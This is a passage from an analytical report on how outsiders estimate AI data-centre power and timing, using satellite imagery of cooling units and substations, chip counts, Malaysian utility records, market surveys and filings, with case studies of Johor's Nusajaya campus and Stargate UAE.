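- At Alibaba's Zhangbei campus in China, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025, so those cooling units were probably off.
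- At a campus in New York state leased to G42's cloud company Core42, Epoch AI counted a second building as operational from March 2026, partly because of the owner's statements. A drone video on 8 May showed no fans turning.
- At QTS's Richmond campus in Virginia, two buildings looked complete in January 2024. Epoch AI did not count them until February 2025, because the substation was unfinished.

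Without such signs, the analysts often assume that a building opens about three months after it looks nearly complete.

Estimating power from the cooling equipment takes a short calculation:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. To estimate IT power, it divides the total cooling capacity by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The overhead factor must lie between 1 and the site's peak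 PUE, so at a peak PUE of 1.2 the building would have 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

Substations provide a second estimate. In 2024 the Memphis utility published an image of xAI's Colossus site that labelled one planned substation as 150 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a third substation nearby was about the same size and so probably had a similar capacity, which the utility's later figures confirmed. However, a substation shows only how much power could reach a site, and it may also serve the neighbours.

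Floor area is a cruder guide to power capacity. Epoch AI assumed that a planned Amazon building in Pennsylvania would have about twice the power capacity of a finished one on the same campus because it was about twice the size. Building size can also expose mistakes. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove much more heat, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

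Chips come last. If a company has disclosed how many it installed, Epoch AI can calculate the power from them:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

The 1.14 figure accounts for IT equipment other than the AI servers. This method is more reliable than counting fans, but companies seldom publish the numbers, so the analysts usually work in the other direction and guess the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

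The estimate of computing power depends heavily on the guess about which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the campus's chip owner as unknown and assumes that the first two buildings hold Nvidia H100s and the rest hold newer B300s. On those assumptions, the campus has the computing power of 584,000 H100s. If every building held H100s, the same 473 MW would support only about 320,000 of them.

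### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives Nusajaya a range of about 340 to 660 MW.

The cooling model's estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Its errors have been smaller so far. The estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI later obtained the real cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of a reference value in the others. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those reference values, so it may do worse on new sites. It also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

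Extra sources reduce the error. For the Abilene campus in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Much of this cross-checking relies on American permits, which often list the number and size of backup generators and sometimes include blueprints. Where governments don't put such documents online, analysts depend more on images and on what companies disclose.

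The timing at Nusajaya is less certain than the cooling. Epoch AI took the first 50 MW from a DayOne web page. It added four more buildings in January 2026 because they looked complete, which brought the total to 240 MW. In early April another four looked mostly complete, with some work continuing at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three months to reach full capacity, so it counted their 233 MW from 2 October. Its latest high-resolution satellite image of the campus dates from 27 March.

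DayOne's own figures are a partial check. It reported 390 MW in service across Johor on 30 January, but this included its Kempas campus and three older buildings at Nusajaya that Epoch AI leaves out. That total is consistent with 240 MW in the newer buildings but doesn't confirm it, and it predates the last four of them. If those four were delayed by a few months, as is common at large American campuses, the newer buildings would still have been at 240 MW in October.

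### Checking company claims at Ajman

Satellite images are particularly useful for checking what a developer says about its own progress. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, compared Khazna's statements about its 100 MW data centre in Ajman with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna's announcement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground at the eastern end of the building, where the foundations were still unfinished. The steel frame seems not to have neared completion until August, about four months after the announcement. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but on any obvious reading the building was less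 advanced than the statement implied.

The structure at Ajman was itself late, so slow building work, and not only the cooling system, may explain much of the delay. The images made Khazna's revised date of December 2026 much more plausible than its original one.

The federation considers satellite images better for tracking construction than use, because the outside of a data centre changes little once it is finished. Images taken before the roof goes on may even show how the racks will be laid out. Images never show the chips, however, and counting fans doesn't reveal how fast the fans run. At Colossus, the estimate based on cooling ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The study isn't a fully independent test of Epoch AI's approach, since its author also worked on Epoch AI's database.

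Some of the limits are regional. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, operators may put substations inside buildings, where satellites can't see the transformers. In rainy regions such as Johor, clouds often block ordinary cameras. Johor's cooling towers can be easy to recognise, though. The federation found clear examples at AirTrunk's data centre in Iskandar Puteri on Google Earth, which is free to use.

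Heat could eventually provide better evidence of use. The satellite company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its images have pixels as small as 3.5 metres, and the federation thinks it could probably detect heat from walls, roofs and cooling equipment. That might distinguish a busy hall from an empty one, though nobody has yet shown that it works for the sites in Johor or the Gulf.

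### What outsiders knew about Stargate UAE

Epoch AI has based its public record of Stargate UAE on a small number of observations.

| Date | What the images showed | What analysts inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | Land clearing for two buildings | Construction had started |
| 16 November 2025 | Two part-built buildings and no clear evidence of others | The pair was three to six months behind Ajman but moving faster |
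| 18 and 23 November 2026 | No newer high-resolution image in the entry | 200 MW on 1 December 2026 and 1 GW on 1 January 2028 |

The two November 2026 dates are when the entry was updated. The 18 and 23 November versions have the same figures and the same latest image, so a recent update doesn't mean that anyone had looked at the site recently.

The 200 MW figure also doesn't seem to come from the images. Epoch AI lists the site's cooling as unknown and, unlike at Nusajaya, doesn't cite its cooling model as evidence. The figure matches the developers' announcement of 200 MW in two buildings. The images confirmed that two large buildings existed and showed when work on them began, but they didn't provide a separate measurement of the power. Epoch AI's usual error range is therefore of little use for judging this figure.

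The opening date also depends partly on Khazna, because Epoch AI based it on the comparison with Ajman, and Khazna supplied the Ajman date after missing its first one.

The forecast for 1 GW depends on a further inference, that each of the eight remaining buildings will take a year and a half, "like the first two buildings". No published image shows those two finished. If the first two take longer than that, January 2028 becomes less likely too.

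Estimates of the site's computing are even weaker. Epoch AI puts the first 200 MW at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s and the full 1 GW at about 2 million. The last 800 MW would therefore provide about 75% more computing per megawatt than the first 200. That gain comes from an assumption about which chips will be available, since nobody had photographed a third building.

Epoch AI can also list forecast capacity as current without a new observation, as it did with the 233 MW at Nusajaya on 2 October. If it treats Stargate UAE the same way, its database will show 200 MW in operation from December 2026, even if no outsider has seen the finished buildings. Readers therefore need the date of the last image as well as the capacity figure.

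### Wartime limits on images

The 2026 war made recent commercial images of the Gulf harder to obtain. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, first delayed the release of its images of the region by four days and then by 14. At the US government's request, it then indefinitely withheld images from 9 March onwards. Vantor, another American company and one of Epoch AI's usual suppliers, also limited access. It is unclear whether these limits still applied in early December 2026.

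The withholding of satellite images may not be the reason Epoch AI's image of Stargate UAE is old. Epoch AI gives no explanation, and its entry for the site also has no high-resolution image from the three and a half months before the withholding began. Its latest satellite image of Nusajaya is also from March 2026, although Malaysia was not at war. Its analysts follow 99 sites and have to pay for each new image, so they may have had other priorities.

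Other images should have remained available, because an American request would not bind the European Union, which owns Sentinel-2, or Airbus, a European company and major seller of sharper images. Airbus could still have set its own limits.

Free Sentinel-2 images could show whether work had begun on a third building at the Abu Dhabi campus, or on all eight. The Federation of American Scientists used such images in November 2025 to follow the roof of the Ajman building, which covers about 100,000 square metres, or around 1,000 pixels. The images couldn't show whether the Abu Dhabi cooling units were in place, because a large fan is smaller than one pixel.

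Public directories also became less useful. Baxtel says in *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Data Center Market* that it has restricted access to addresses and coordinates in the region because of the geopolitical situation, and its page on Humain's Riyadh site marks the location as withheld. People who already know where a building is can still look for it in free images, but anyone else must now find the location first.

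### Was the location of Stargate UAE a secret?

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the site's location was not publicly known until Iran's armed forces released their video in April, but Epoch AI's record casts some doubt on this.

Epoch AI's database covered only 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched on 4 November 2025. The UAE entry must have been added later, but it shows only the date of its last update, so it isn't clear when it was first published. Its most optimistic forecast for reaching 1 GW assumes that eight more buildings start in December 2025, which suggests that the forecast was written around then. The analysts had therefore probably identified the site by around the end of 2025, some four months before the video.

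They may not have published it at once, so Reuters could still be right. The entry also gives the address only as "Abu Dhabi", although Epoch AI's satellite viewer is designed to show buildings and equipment on the image. In any case, the location could not have stayed secret for long. The American and Emirati governments had announced a campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, and anyone with free satellite images could have searched the emirate for new construction on that scale.

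### Which sites the database covers

The database grew from 13 sites in November 2025 to 75 on 4 August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), and to 99 around the end of November. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Most of the sites opened in 2024 or later, or are under construction and likely to be finished. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to get a better global balance.

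In the new hubs, it covers DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses in Johor, Oracle's site in Batam and Stargate UAE. That is enough to follow some of the largest projects but not whole countries. At the end of January 2026, DayOne's 390 MW was a little over two-fifths of Johor's operational capacity, so even a complete record of DayOne's buildings would miss more than half of the state's capacity. Most of the UAE's older data centres are too small or opened too early to qualify.

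Saudi Arabia is even less visible. Humain's working AMD cluster was not listed as a site of its own in Globaia's copy of the data from 4 September 2026, although AMD had announced four days earlier that the cluster was serving customers. The copy ranks sites by the computing they are expected to reach, and none of the 36 smallest is in Saudi Arabia, Johor, Thailand or India. The largest of the 36, a Meta site in Indiana, has 178 MW of IT power and the equivalent of about 203,000 H100s. Humain planned to deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, and each would have to equal more than 15 H100s for the cluster to rank above the Indiana site. No current chip is that powerful, so the cluster would have been among the 36 smallest if it had been listed.

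Only a much bigger Saudi project could have been included, and few projects of that size had started construction. Humain hired its infrastructure contractor for the Al-Saad campus that same month. A database of this kind is meant to leave out sites that exist mainly in announcements, so their absence doesn't mean the analysts overlooked them.

### Dispersed and underground sites

If the UAE disperses the later phases of its campus or buries some of them, as officials were considering after the war, outsiders will lose much of this evidence. Analysts could not use images to tell when an underground hall's roof went on or to measure its floor area. Images could still show the excavation, the piles of removed rock, the new roads and the power lines. A 100 MW hall also produces at least 100 MW of heat, which the operator has to remove. If the operator put cooling towers on the surface nearby,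 analysts could count them as usual. If it piped the heat to a distant plant or into the sea, they might see a substation and a tunnel entrance but have little idea how much computing the site held.

Spreading the capacity over many smaller sites would make them harder to find and more expensive to watch. Supplying the remaining 4 GW would take 40 sites of 100 MW each. A recent high-resolution image typically costs between several hundred and several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If one $1,000 image covered each site, quarterly images would cost $4,000 a year for one campus and $160,000 for 40 sites. The federation also doubts that analysts can reliably find data centres from images alone, because many look too much like other industrial buildings.

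If analysts did find every dispersed site, some of their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, so their national total could be more accurate than an estimate for one giant campus. But if the sites shared a standard design and analysts used the wrong cooling model for it, they would make the same error at all 40 sites.

### Why leased buildings are hard to read

Johor already has this problem on a smaller scale, because much of its capacity is in colocation buildings with several possible tenants. Data Center Map, a directory, lists five sites belonging to four operators, including Microsoft, within about 600 metres of another operator's data centre in the Nusa Cemerlang Industrial Park. An analyst would have to work out which generators and cooling units belonged to which building, and whether a nearby substation served one of them, several or a factory next door. This is easier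 on a campus built for one company, where nearly everything inside the fence belongs to the same project.

Even a correct estimate of a whole building's capacity may not show how much AI computing it contains. In Atlanta, xAI uses part of a building that QTS leases to several tenants, and the cooling equipment serves the other tenants too. Epoch AI therefore based its 17 MW figure for xAI on chip numbers from documents filed with a local development authority. In Melbourne, Epoch AI counted 53 cooling units on a building used by the cloud company Firmus, more than Firmus's 18,400 announced chips needed. It listed only the 41 MW those chips would use, because it did not know who would use the remaining capacity.

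Both estimates depended on a company or public body disclosing the number of chips, which images can't show. Even at Nusajaya, a large campus with a single operator, Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. In a shared industrial park, it might estimate a hall's total power fairly accurately and still be unable to tell whether the hall was being used to train AI models, being used to run an online shop, or had no tenant yet.

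## Do electricity records and market surveys agree on how much was built?

Malaysia's electricity records and market surveys roughly agree that about 1 GW of data-centre IT capacity was running at the end of 2025. The surveys disagree about future capacity, and their estimates of Johor's pipeline alone differ almost threefold. Records from TNB, the electricity utility, can also be misleading, because by the end of 2025 it had connected sites with 4.5 GW of contracted maximum demand, most of it probably for unfinished buildings.

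### TNB's figures for Peninsular Malaysia

TNB reports the load of the peninsula's data centres to investors each quarter. In *Powering Malaysia's Next Infrastructure Supercycle*, a report from the Malaysian bank Kenanga, Teh (2026) collects these figures from March 2024 to December 2025 and gives the contracted demand of the sites TNB completed each year.

Press reports fill most of the gaps. The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* covers September 2024, and its *Data centre's robust expansion to drive electricity demand, says Kenanga IB* (2025) covers March 2025. *Data centres continue to power TNB prospects* and mympcapital's *Electricity Demand Surge in Q2!* (2025), a blog copy of a news article, cover June 2025. Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026* has the figures for September 2025, and The Star's *TNB demand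 surges on data centre expansion* has the figures for March 2026.

| Date | Load (MW) | Completed sites | Their contracted demand (GW) | All signed agreements (GW) | Load as share of contracted demand at completed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 248 | 17 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 405 | 18 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 21% |
| March 2025 | 485 | 21 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 17% |
| June 2025 | 603 | 24 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 17% |
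| September 2025 | 710 | 29 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 850 | 35 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 19% |
| March 2026 | 1,054 | 36 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 23% |
| June 2026 (estimate) | About 1,300 | – | – | – | – |
| September 2026 (estimate) | 1,500 to 1,600 | – | – | – | – |

The last two rows are estimates because TNB (2026) gave no data-centre load in its first-half results statement, and no later reading appears to be public. *Data centres account for 9.28% of total electricity consumption* (The Star, 2026) reports a September figure from the Energy Commission, Malaysia's power regulator. *FY25 Result Above Slightly* (Teh, 2026) reports that the peninsula generated 144,044 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2025, an average of 16.4 GW. If generation grew by 5% in 2026, 9.28% of it would be 1.6 GW, or perhaps 1.5 GW after power-line losses. The June estimate is halfway between the March reading and the September estimate.

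The September estimate is rough, because the regulator's percentage may cover a single month or include the Malaysian states on Borneo. But it fits the energy ministry's projection, reported in Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026), that data centres would use 7% of electricity in 2026. That would average about 1.2 GW over the year, compared with 850 MW at the start of the year.

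Some published load readings conflict. Focus Malaysia gives 503 MW for June 2025, probably a misprint, since both Teh and the blog give 603 MW. For March 2024, The Star gives 100 MW and Teh gives 148 MW. Load grew 8.5-fold from then to the end of 2025 if The Star's figure is right, or 5.7-fold if Teh's is.

It is also unclear whether "load utilisation" is an average or a peak. According to mympcapital, data centres used 1,852 GWh in the first half of 2025, or an average of 426 MW. If load had grown steadily between TNB's readings for December, March and June, it would have averaged about 495 MW. TNB may be reporting something closer to the peak, or most of each quarter's growth may have come in its last weeks.

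The peninsula's peak demand is a partial check on the series. It reached a record of about 21.5 GW on 23 April 2026, up from 21 GW in May 2025, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. Data-centre load rose by roughly the same amount between those dates, so it could account for the whole increase. Commercial electricity sales, which include data centres, grew 14% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026).

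### Why is load so far below contracted demand?

The main reason is probably that TNB finishes its part of a project long before the developer does. The 1.7 GW that The Star reported in September 2024 was the demand that TNB had built electrical infrastructure to support. Free Malaysia Today's *TNB remains resilient, focuses on stable supply and value for rakyat* (2026) similarly calls the 4.5 GW "planned" supply capacity for future demand. At Princeton Digital Group's Sedenak campus, for example, only 52 MW of TNB's 190 MW was ready in the first year.

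Surveys of finished buildings show how much of the gap comes from this. AMRO put Malaysia's operational capacity at 860 to 1,000 MW at the end of 2025. Cushman & Wakefield's figures imply about 900 MW for Johor alone and perhaps 1,100 MW for all of Malaysia. At a PUE of 1.4, data centres with 860 to 1,100 MW of IT capacity could draw at most 1.2 to 1.5 GW.

| Peninsular Malaysia, December 2025 | GW |
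|---|---|
| Contracted maximum demand at completed sites | 4.5 |
| The most that finished halls could draw | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Load | 0.85 |

Load was therefore 55% to 71% of what the finished halls could draw, close to the 60% to 80% that Epoch AI considers typical of AI data centres. The electricity records and the surveys agree well here, and also on growth during 2025, when Johor added about 498 MW of IT power, which could draw up to 700 MW, and the peninsula's load rose by 445 MW.

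The other 3.0 to 3.3 GW was contracted for halls that did not yet exist, or was spare margin in the contracts. Together, these made up more than four-fifths of the gap between contracted demand and load.

Some of the remaining gap arises because customers fill data centres gradually, so a finished hall can go months before it earns much or draws much power. Business Today reports that YTL Power, a listed Malaysian company with data centres in Johor, earned RM59 million before tax from its data centres in the first quarter of 2026 and RM244 million in the second, when customers filled its existing 150 MW.

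But slow filling at finished buildings can't explain most of the gap. Sites that TNB had completed by December 2024 had 1.9 GW of contracted demand. Even if they accounted for all of the load a year later, they were using only 44% of that contracted demand. The true share was lower, because newer sites must have drawn some power. Developers that build a campus in phases over several years would produce this pattern.

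Teh is more optimistic, describing the unused capacity as pent-up demand that will appear through 2026 as operators fill completed facilities with servers. This may be right for the few hundred megawatts of finished halls that were not yet heavily used, but developers must still build the data centres for most of the 4.5 GW.

A chip shortage probably had little effect before late 2026. Most buyers in Malaysia didn't need an American licence until November, and the finished halls were about as heavily used as normal. Only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space was vacant in 2026, compared with 20.5% in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

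Speculative booking, the "phantom demand" that worried Malaysia's government, is harder to rule out. All the data centres have "take-or-pay" terms for their first five years of operation, according to a report by the bank RHB cited in *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*. These terms make customers pay for an agreed amount of electricity even if they use less, so reserving far too much is expensive. But the cost depends on the agreed amount, and a developer that has not started operating may pay little.

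Outsiders can't tell from TNB's figures whether a developer intends to build a later phase or has only reserved capacity for it just in case. Either way, the phase counts towards the 4.5 GW and draws no power. The yearly demand declarations in the new agreements should make this easier to tell if TNB publishes them.

The percentage also depends on which contracts are counted. TechRepublic compares the 405 MW load of December 2024 with the 5.9 GW total for all 38 agreements signed by then, which gives 7%. This is a third of the share at completed sites, because 20 of the 38 projects did not yet have a completed connection.

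### Reconciling the surveys of Johor

Published totals for Johor run from under 600 MW to more than 9,000 MW. Most of the difference comes from how many unbuilt projects each total includes.

| Date | MW | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1,500 | Operational capacity and some of the pipeline | DC Byte, via Chandler |
| Five years to about mid-2025 | 574 | Capacity added | JLL |
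| Mid-2025 | 5,775 | All stages, from live halls to early plans | DC Byte |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 5,800 | All stages, including 2,000 MW newly announced | Knight Frank |
| April 2026 | 5,350 | 850 completed, 1,800 under construction, 2,700 in the rest of the pipeline | JLL |
| Probably mid-2026 | 4,198 | Operational, under construction and planned | Cushman & Wakefield |
| 2026 | 9,652 | 1,110 live and 8,542 in the pipeline | Knight Frank |

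The two figures of about 5.8 GW for 2025 probably come from the same count, so their agreement adds little confidence. The Star's *Johor anchoring regional data centre boom* attributes its figure to Knight Frank, which has used DC Byte's data in other surveys, and DC Byte's own total rounds to 5.8 GW.

JLL's 574 MW looks low beside the 850 MW it describes as completed. Ong (2026), in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, reports both figures and gives Johor's growth as 5,262%. An increase of 574 MW at that rate would take Johor from 11 MW to about 585 MW. That total is close to Cushman & Wakefield's estimate of about 560 MW for mid-2025, so the 574 MW probably covers an earlier period than the 850 MW. JLL may also count some finished buildings as completed before customers can use them.

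The same article quotes JLL as saying capacity has grown about 70% a year since 2020. This can't refer to Johor, because 70% growth for five years would multiply capacity by only 14, while a 5,262% increase multiplies it by almost 54. It probably refers to Malaysia as a whole, since the article gives the same rate for the national forecast.

Knight Frank and Cushman & Wakefield disagree much more in 2026, although reports attribute the same operational capacity, 1,110 MW, to both. Subtracting that from Cushman & Wakefield's total leaves a pipeline of 3,088 MW, compared with Knight Frank's 8,542 MW. They apparently disagree about which plans are serious enough to include.

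TNB's supply agreements provide a check on these totals, because a large data centre can hardly operate without one. The agreements signed by March 2026 covered 8.3 GW of maximum demand across the whole peninsula. The table below converts each Johor total to maximum demand, assuming the totals measure IT power and the PUE is 1.4.

| Survey of Johor | Total (MW of IT power) | Maximum demand needed (GW) |
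|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield | 4,198 | 5.9 |
| JLL | 5,350 | 7.5 |
| Knight Frank | 9,652 | 13.5 |

Cushman & Wakefield's total is well within TNB's supply agreements. JLL's would fit only if Johor had about 90% of the contracted demand, which is unlikely given how much developers are building around Kuala Lumpur. Knight Frank's is 5 GW more than TNB had agreed to supply to the entire peninsula. Some of the projects in Knight Frank's total may be among the 10 GW that, according to Focus Malaysia, TNB was still discussing with developers. Knight Frank's pipeline therefore shows what developers hope to build, and Cushman & Wakefield's is a better guide to what could get power.

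Like the surveys, reports of TNB's figures differ over what counts as "under construction". TNB and the energy ministry describe 23 projects totalling 3.8 GW as under construction in March, but The Star's *Demand for energy to power utilities stocks* (2026) gives 1.8 GW. The larger figure seems to include every signed project without a completed connection, since the 23 projects and the 36 completed ones make up all 59 agreements. In December 2025, Teh listed seven signed projects on which work had not begun.

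Wood Mackenzie reportedly gives a figure of 3.8 GW for Johor, which may be for the whole peninsula. The same number appears twice in TNB's peninsula-wide figures, for contracted demand at completed sites in September 2025 and for the 23 unfinished projects in March 2026. The second is the more likely source, because Wood Mackenzie published its study in June 2026. But Knight Frank's 2025 figure for Johor, 5.8 GW, also falls to 3.8 GW if the new announcements are excluded, so the match with TNB could be a coincidence. The 3.8 GW can't be Johor's operational capacity, which was 1.1 GW.

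### How accurate were the forecasts?

Forecasts of how quickly data centres would open or start drawing power have mostly been too high. TNB forecast total electricity demand more accurately. Data centres are a small part of that total, and growth in one sector can offset a fall in another.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TNB's management, late 2024: data-centre load by the end of 2024 | 1,020 to 1,190 MW | 405 MW |
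| Developers' schedules, mid-2024: openings in Johor by the end of 2024 | 348 MW | About 169 MW |
| TNB, late 2024: growth in electricity demand in 2024 | 5.8% to 6.3% | 6.2% |
| TNB, mid-2025: growth in electricity demand in 2025 | 2.8% to 3.8% | 2.3% |
| JLL, April 2026: Malaysia's capacity at the end of 2026 | 2,055 MW | Probably lower |

The first forecast was the least accurate. TNB's managers expected load to reach 60% to 70% of connected capacity by the end of 2024, according to a Hong Leong Investment Bank report cited by The Star. With 1.7 GW connected, load would have had to rise from 248 MW in September to at least 1,020 MW in December. That 772 MW increase would have been almost four times the largest quarterly rise in TNB's figures to March 2026. Load first passed 1,020 MW in early 2026, more than a year late, when connected capacity had grown to 4.5 GW.

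The managers may have been describing a typical data centre once it is full. Finished halls do seem to reach about 60% of their maximum draw. But their estimate failed as a forecast for all connected capacity because so many of the halls had not been built.

JLL's forecast could still come true, but only with an exceptional second half of 2026. If Johor kept up its first-half pace, it would have about 1,320 MW at the end of the year. The rest of Malaysia would then need more than 700 MW to meet the forecast, compared with the 119 MW it had in mid-2024. Even if builders finished all 602 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counted as under construction in Johor, the rest of the country would need about 340 MW.

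Electricity use does not rule out the forecast. If the PUE was 1.4 and computers used 60% to 80% of their capacity, September's load of 1.5 to 1.6 GW suggests 1.3 to 1.9 GW of operational IT capacity. Malaysia would have needed to be near the top of that range in September to reach 2,055 MW by December.

Forecasts for later years also depend on how much contracted demand will become load. Teh tests the grid against data-centre demand that grows by 1,330 MW a year until 2030, which is the difference between the 7.5 GW contracted and the 850 MW in use in December 2025, spread over five years. This scenario assumes that every customer will draw its full contracted demand by 2030. That is sensible for checking whether Malaysia has enough power stations, but it is a poor prediction of load, because load grew by only 445 MW in 2025 and even the faster growth estimated for mid-2026 is about 1,000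 MW a year.

The energy ministry projects that data centres will use 73,274 GWh in 2035, or 31% of all electricity, according to Bernama. That is an average demand of about 8.4 GW, slightly more than the maximum demand in all the agreements signed by March 2026. The ministry must therefore expect developers to sign many more agreements and build most of the capacity they cover.

### What company filings and customs data add

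Filings show who the buyers and builders are, unlike satellite images or TNB's totals. Malaysian companies announce large land sales and building contracts through the stock exchange, and Teh lists those connected with data centres. The list has 16 land sales in Johor between November 2023 and April 2026, covering about 728 acres. At the density Princeton Digital Group planned for Sedenak, that is enough land for about 3.5 GW. This is close to Cushman & Wakefield's total, though not every buyer will build, and other developers bought land from private sellers.

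One of the buyers was Megaspeed International, which agreed in August 2025 to pay RM263 million for 52.5 acres in Johor. It appears to be the company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026. Anyone reading the filings could have seen its plans for Johor more than a year earlier.

Building contracts are less reliable evidence. Teh lists 22 contracts worth about RM18.3 billion since March 2024. Only seven of them, worth RM3.1 billion, were in Johor, and every contract awarded after May 2025 was in another state. Surveys show Johor adding about 550 MW in the year to mid-2026, but the contract list makes it look like a minor market where building had nearly stopped. Many operators in Johor presumably hire contractors that are not listed on Malaysia's stock exchange.

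Completion dates in the filings are also only plans. In June 2024 the builder IJM won a contract for a TM Technology data centre in Iskandar Puteri, with completion due in the third quarter of 2025. This is probably the TM Nxera site, where a neighbour said land clearing began only in 2025.

Operators' financial results can be more useful, because auditors check a listed company's annual accounts and revenue usually depends on customers moving in. YTL Power's rise in profit supports its statement that its 150 MW is full. The company expects to complete another 200 MW by June 2027, and investors can then check whether revenue rises. Private operators don't have to publish such results, and a company with several businesses may not report its data centres separately.

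Customs data could provide a separate check on how many servers arrive. Governments publish the value of imports by tariff code and country of origin, often monthly. Subtracting Khazna's building costs from Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE leaves roughly $26 million to $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment. At that price, $1 billion of imported AI servers would fill about 33 to 38 MW of data-centre capacity.

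This calculation gives at best an upper limit for a whole country. The tariff codes cover ordinary computers as well as AI servers, which cost far more per megawatt. Malaysia also assembles servers for export, so analysts would have to subtract exports and imported parts that factories use. Smuggling would inflate the figures too, and national totals don't show which servers went to Johor.

If server imports rose sharply and TNB's load did not follow within several months, the servers were probably in storage, waiting for power or on their way to another country. If both rose together, operators were probably installing the servers in Malaysia.

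### Could outsiders run the same check in the Gulf?

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to publish a figure for data-centre load. Their main utilities are listed on local stock exchanges and publish regular results, but these don't seem to separate data centres from other customers. Saudi Arabia has an official series of operational capacity, and its ministry lists the power available on the grid, but neither source shows how much electricity the finished halls use.

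A single figure for the power that Saudi data centres draw would make the Saudi series much easier to test. If the 467 MW reported for early 2026 is IT capacity in working halls, those halls should draw roughly 390 to 520 MW at a PUE of 1.4 and normal use. A much lower figure would suggest that many halls were empty or that the ministry had counted unfinished ones.

In the UAE, data centres are still too small to stand out in national electricity figures. The 376 MW that Knight Frank counted in October 2025 would draw about 320 to 420 MW on the same assumptions, or around 2% of the country's average demand. An ordinary year's growth in data centres adds about 0.3% to demand, which a hot summer could easily hide. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would add about 1% once in full use. That might be visible in Abu Dhabi's own monthly figures, particularly in winter, when people use less air conditioning.
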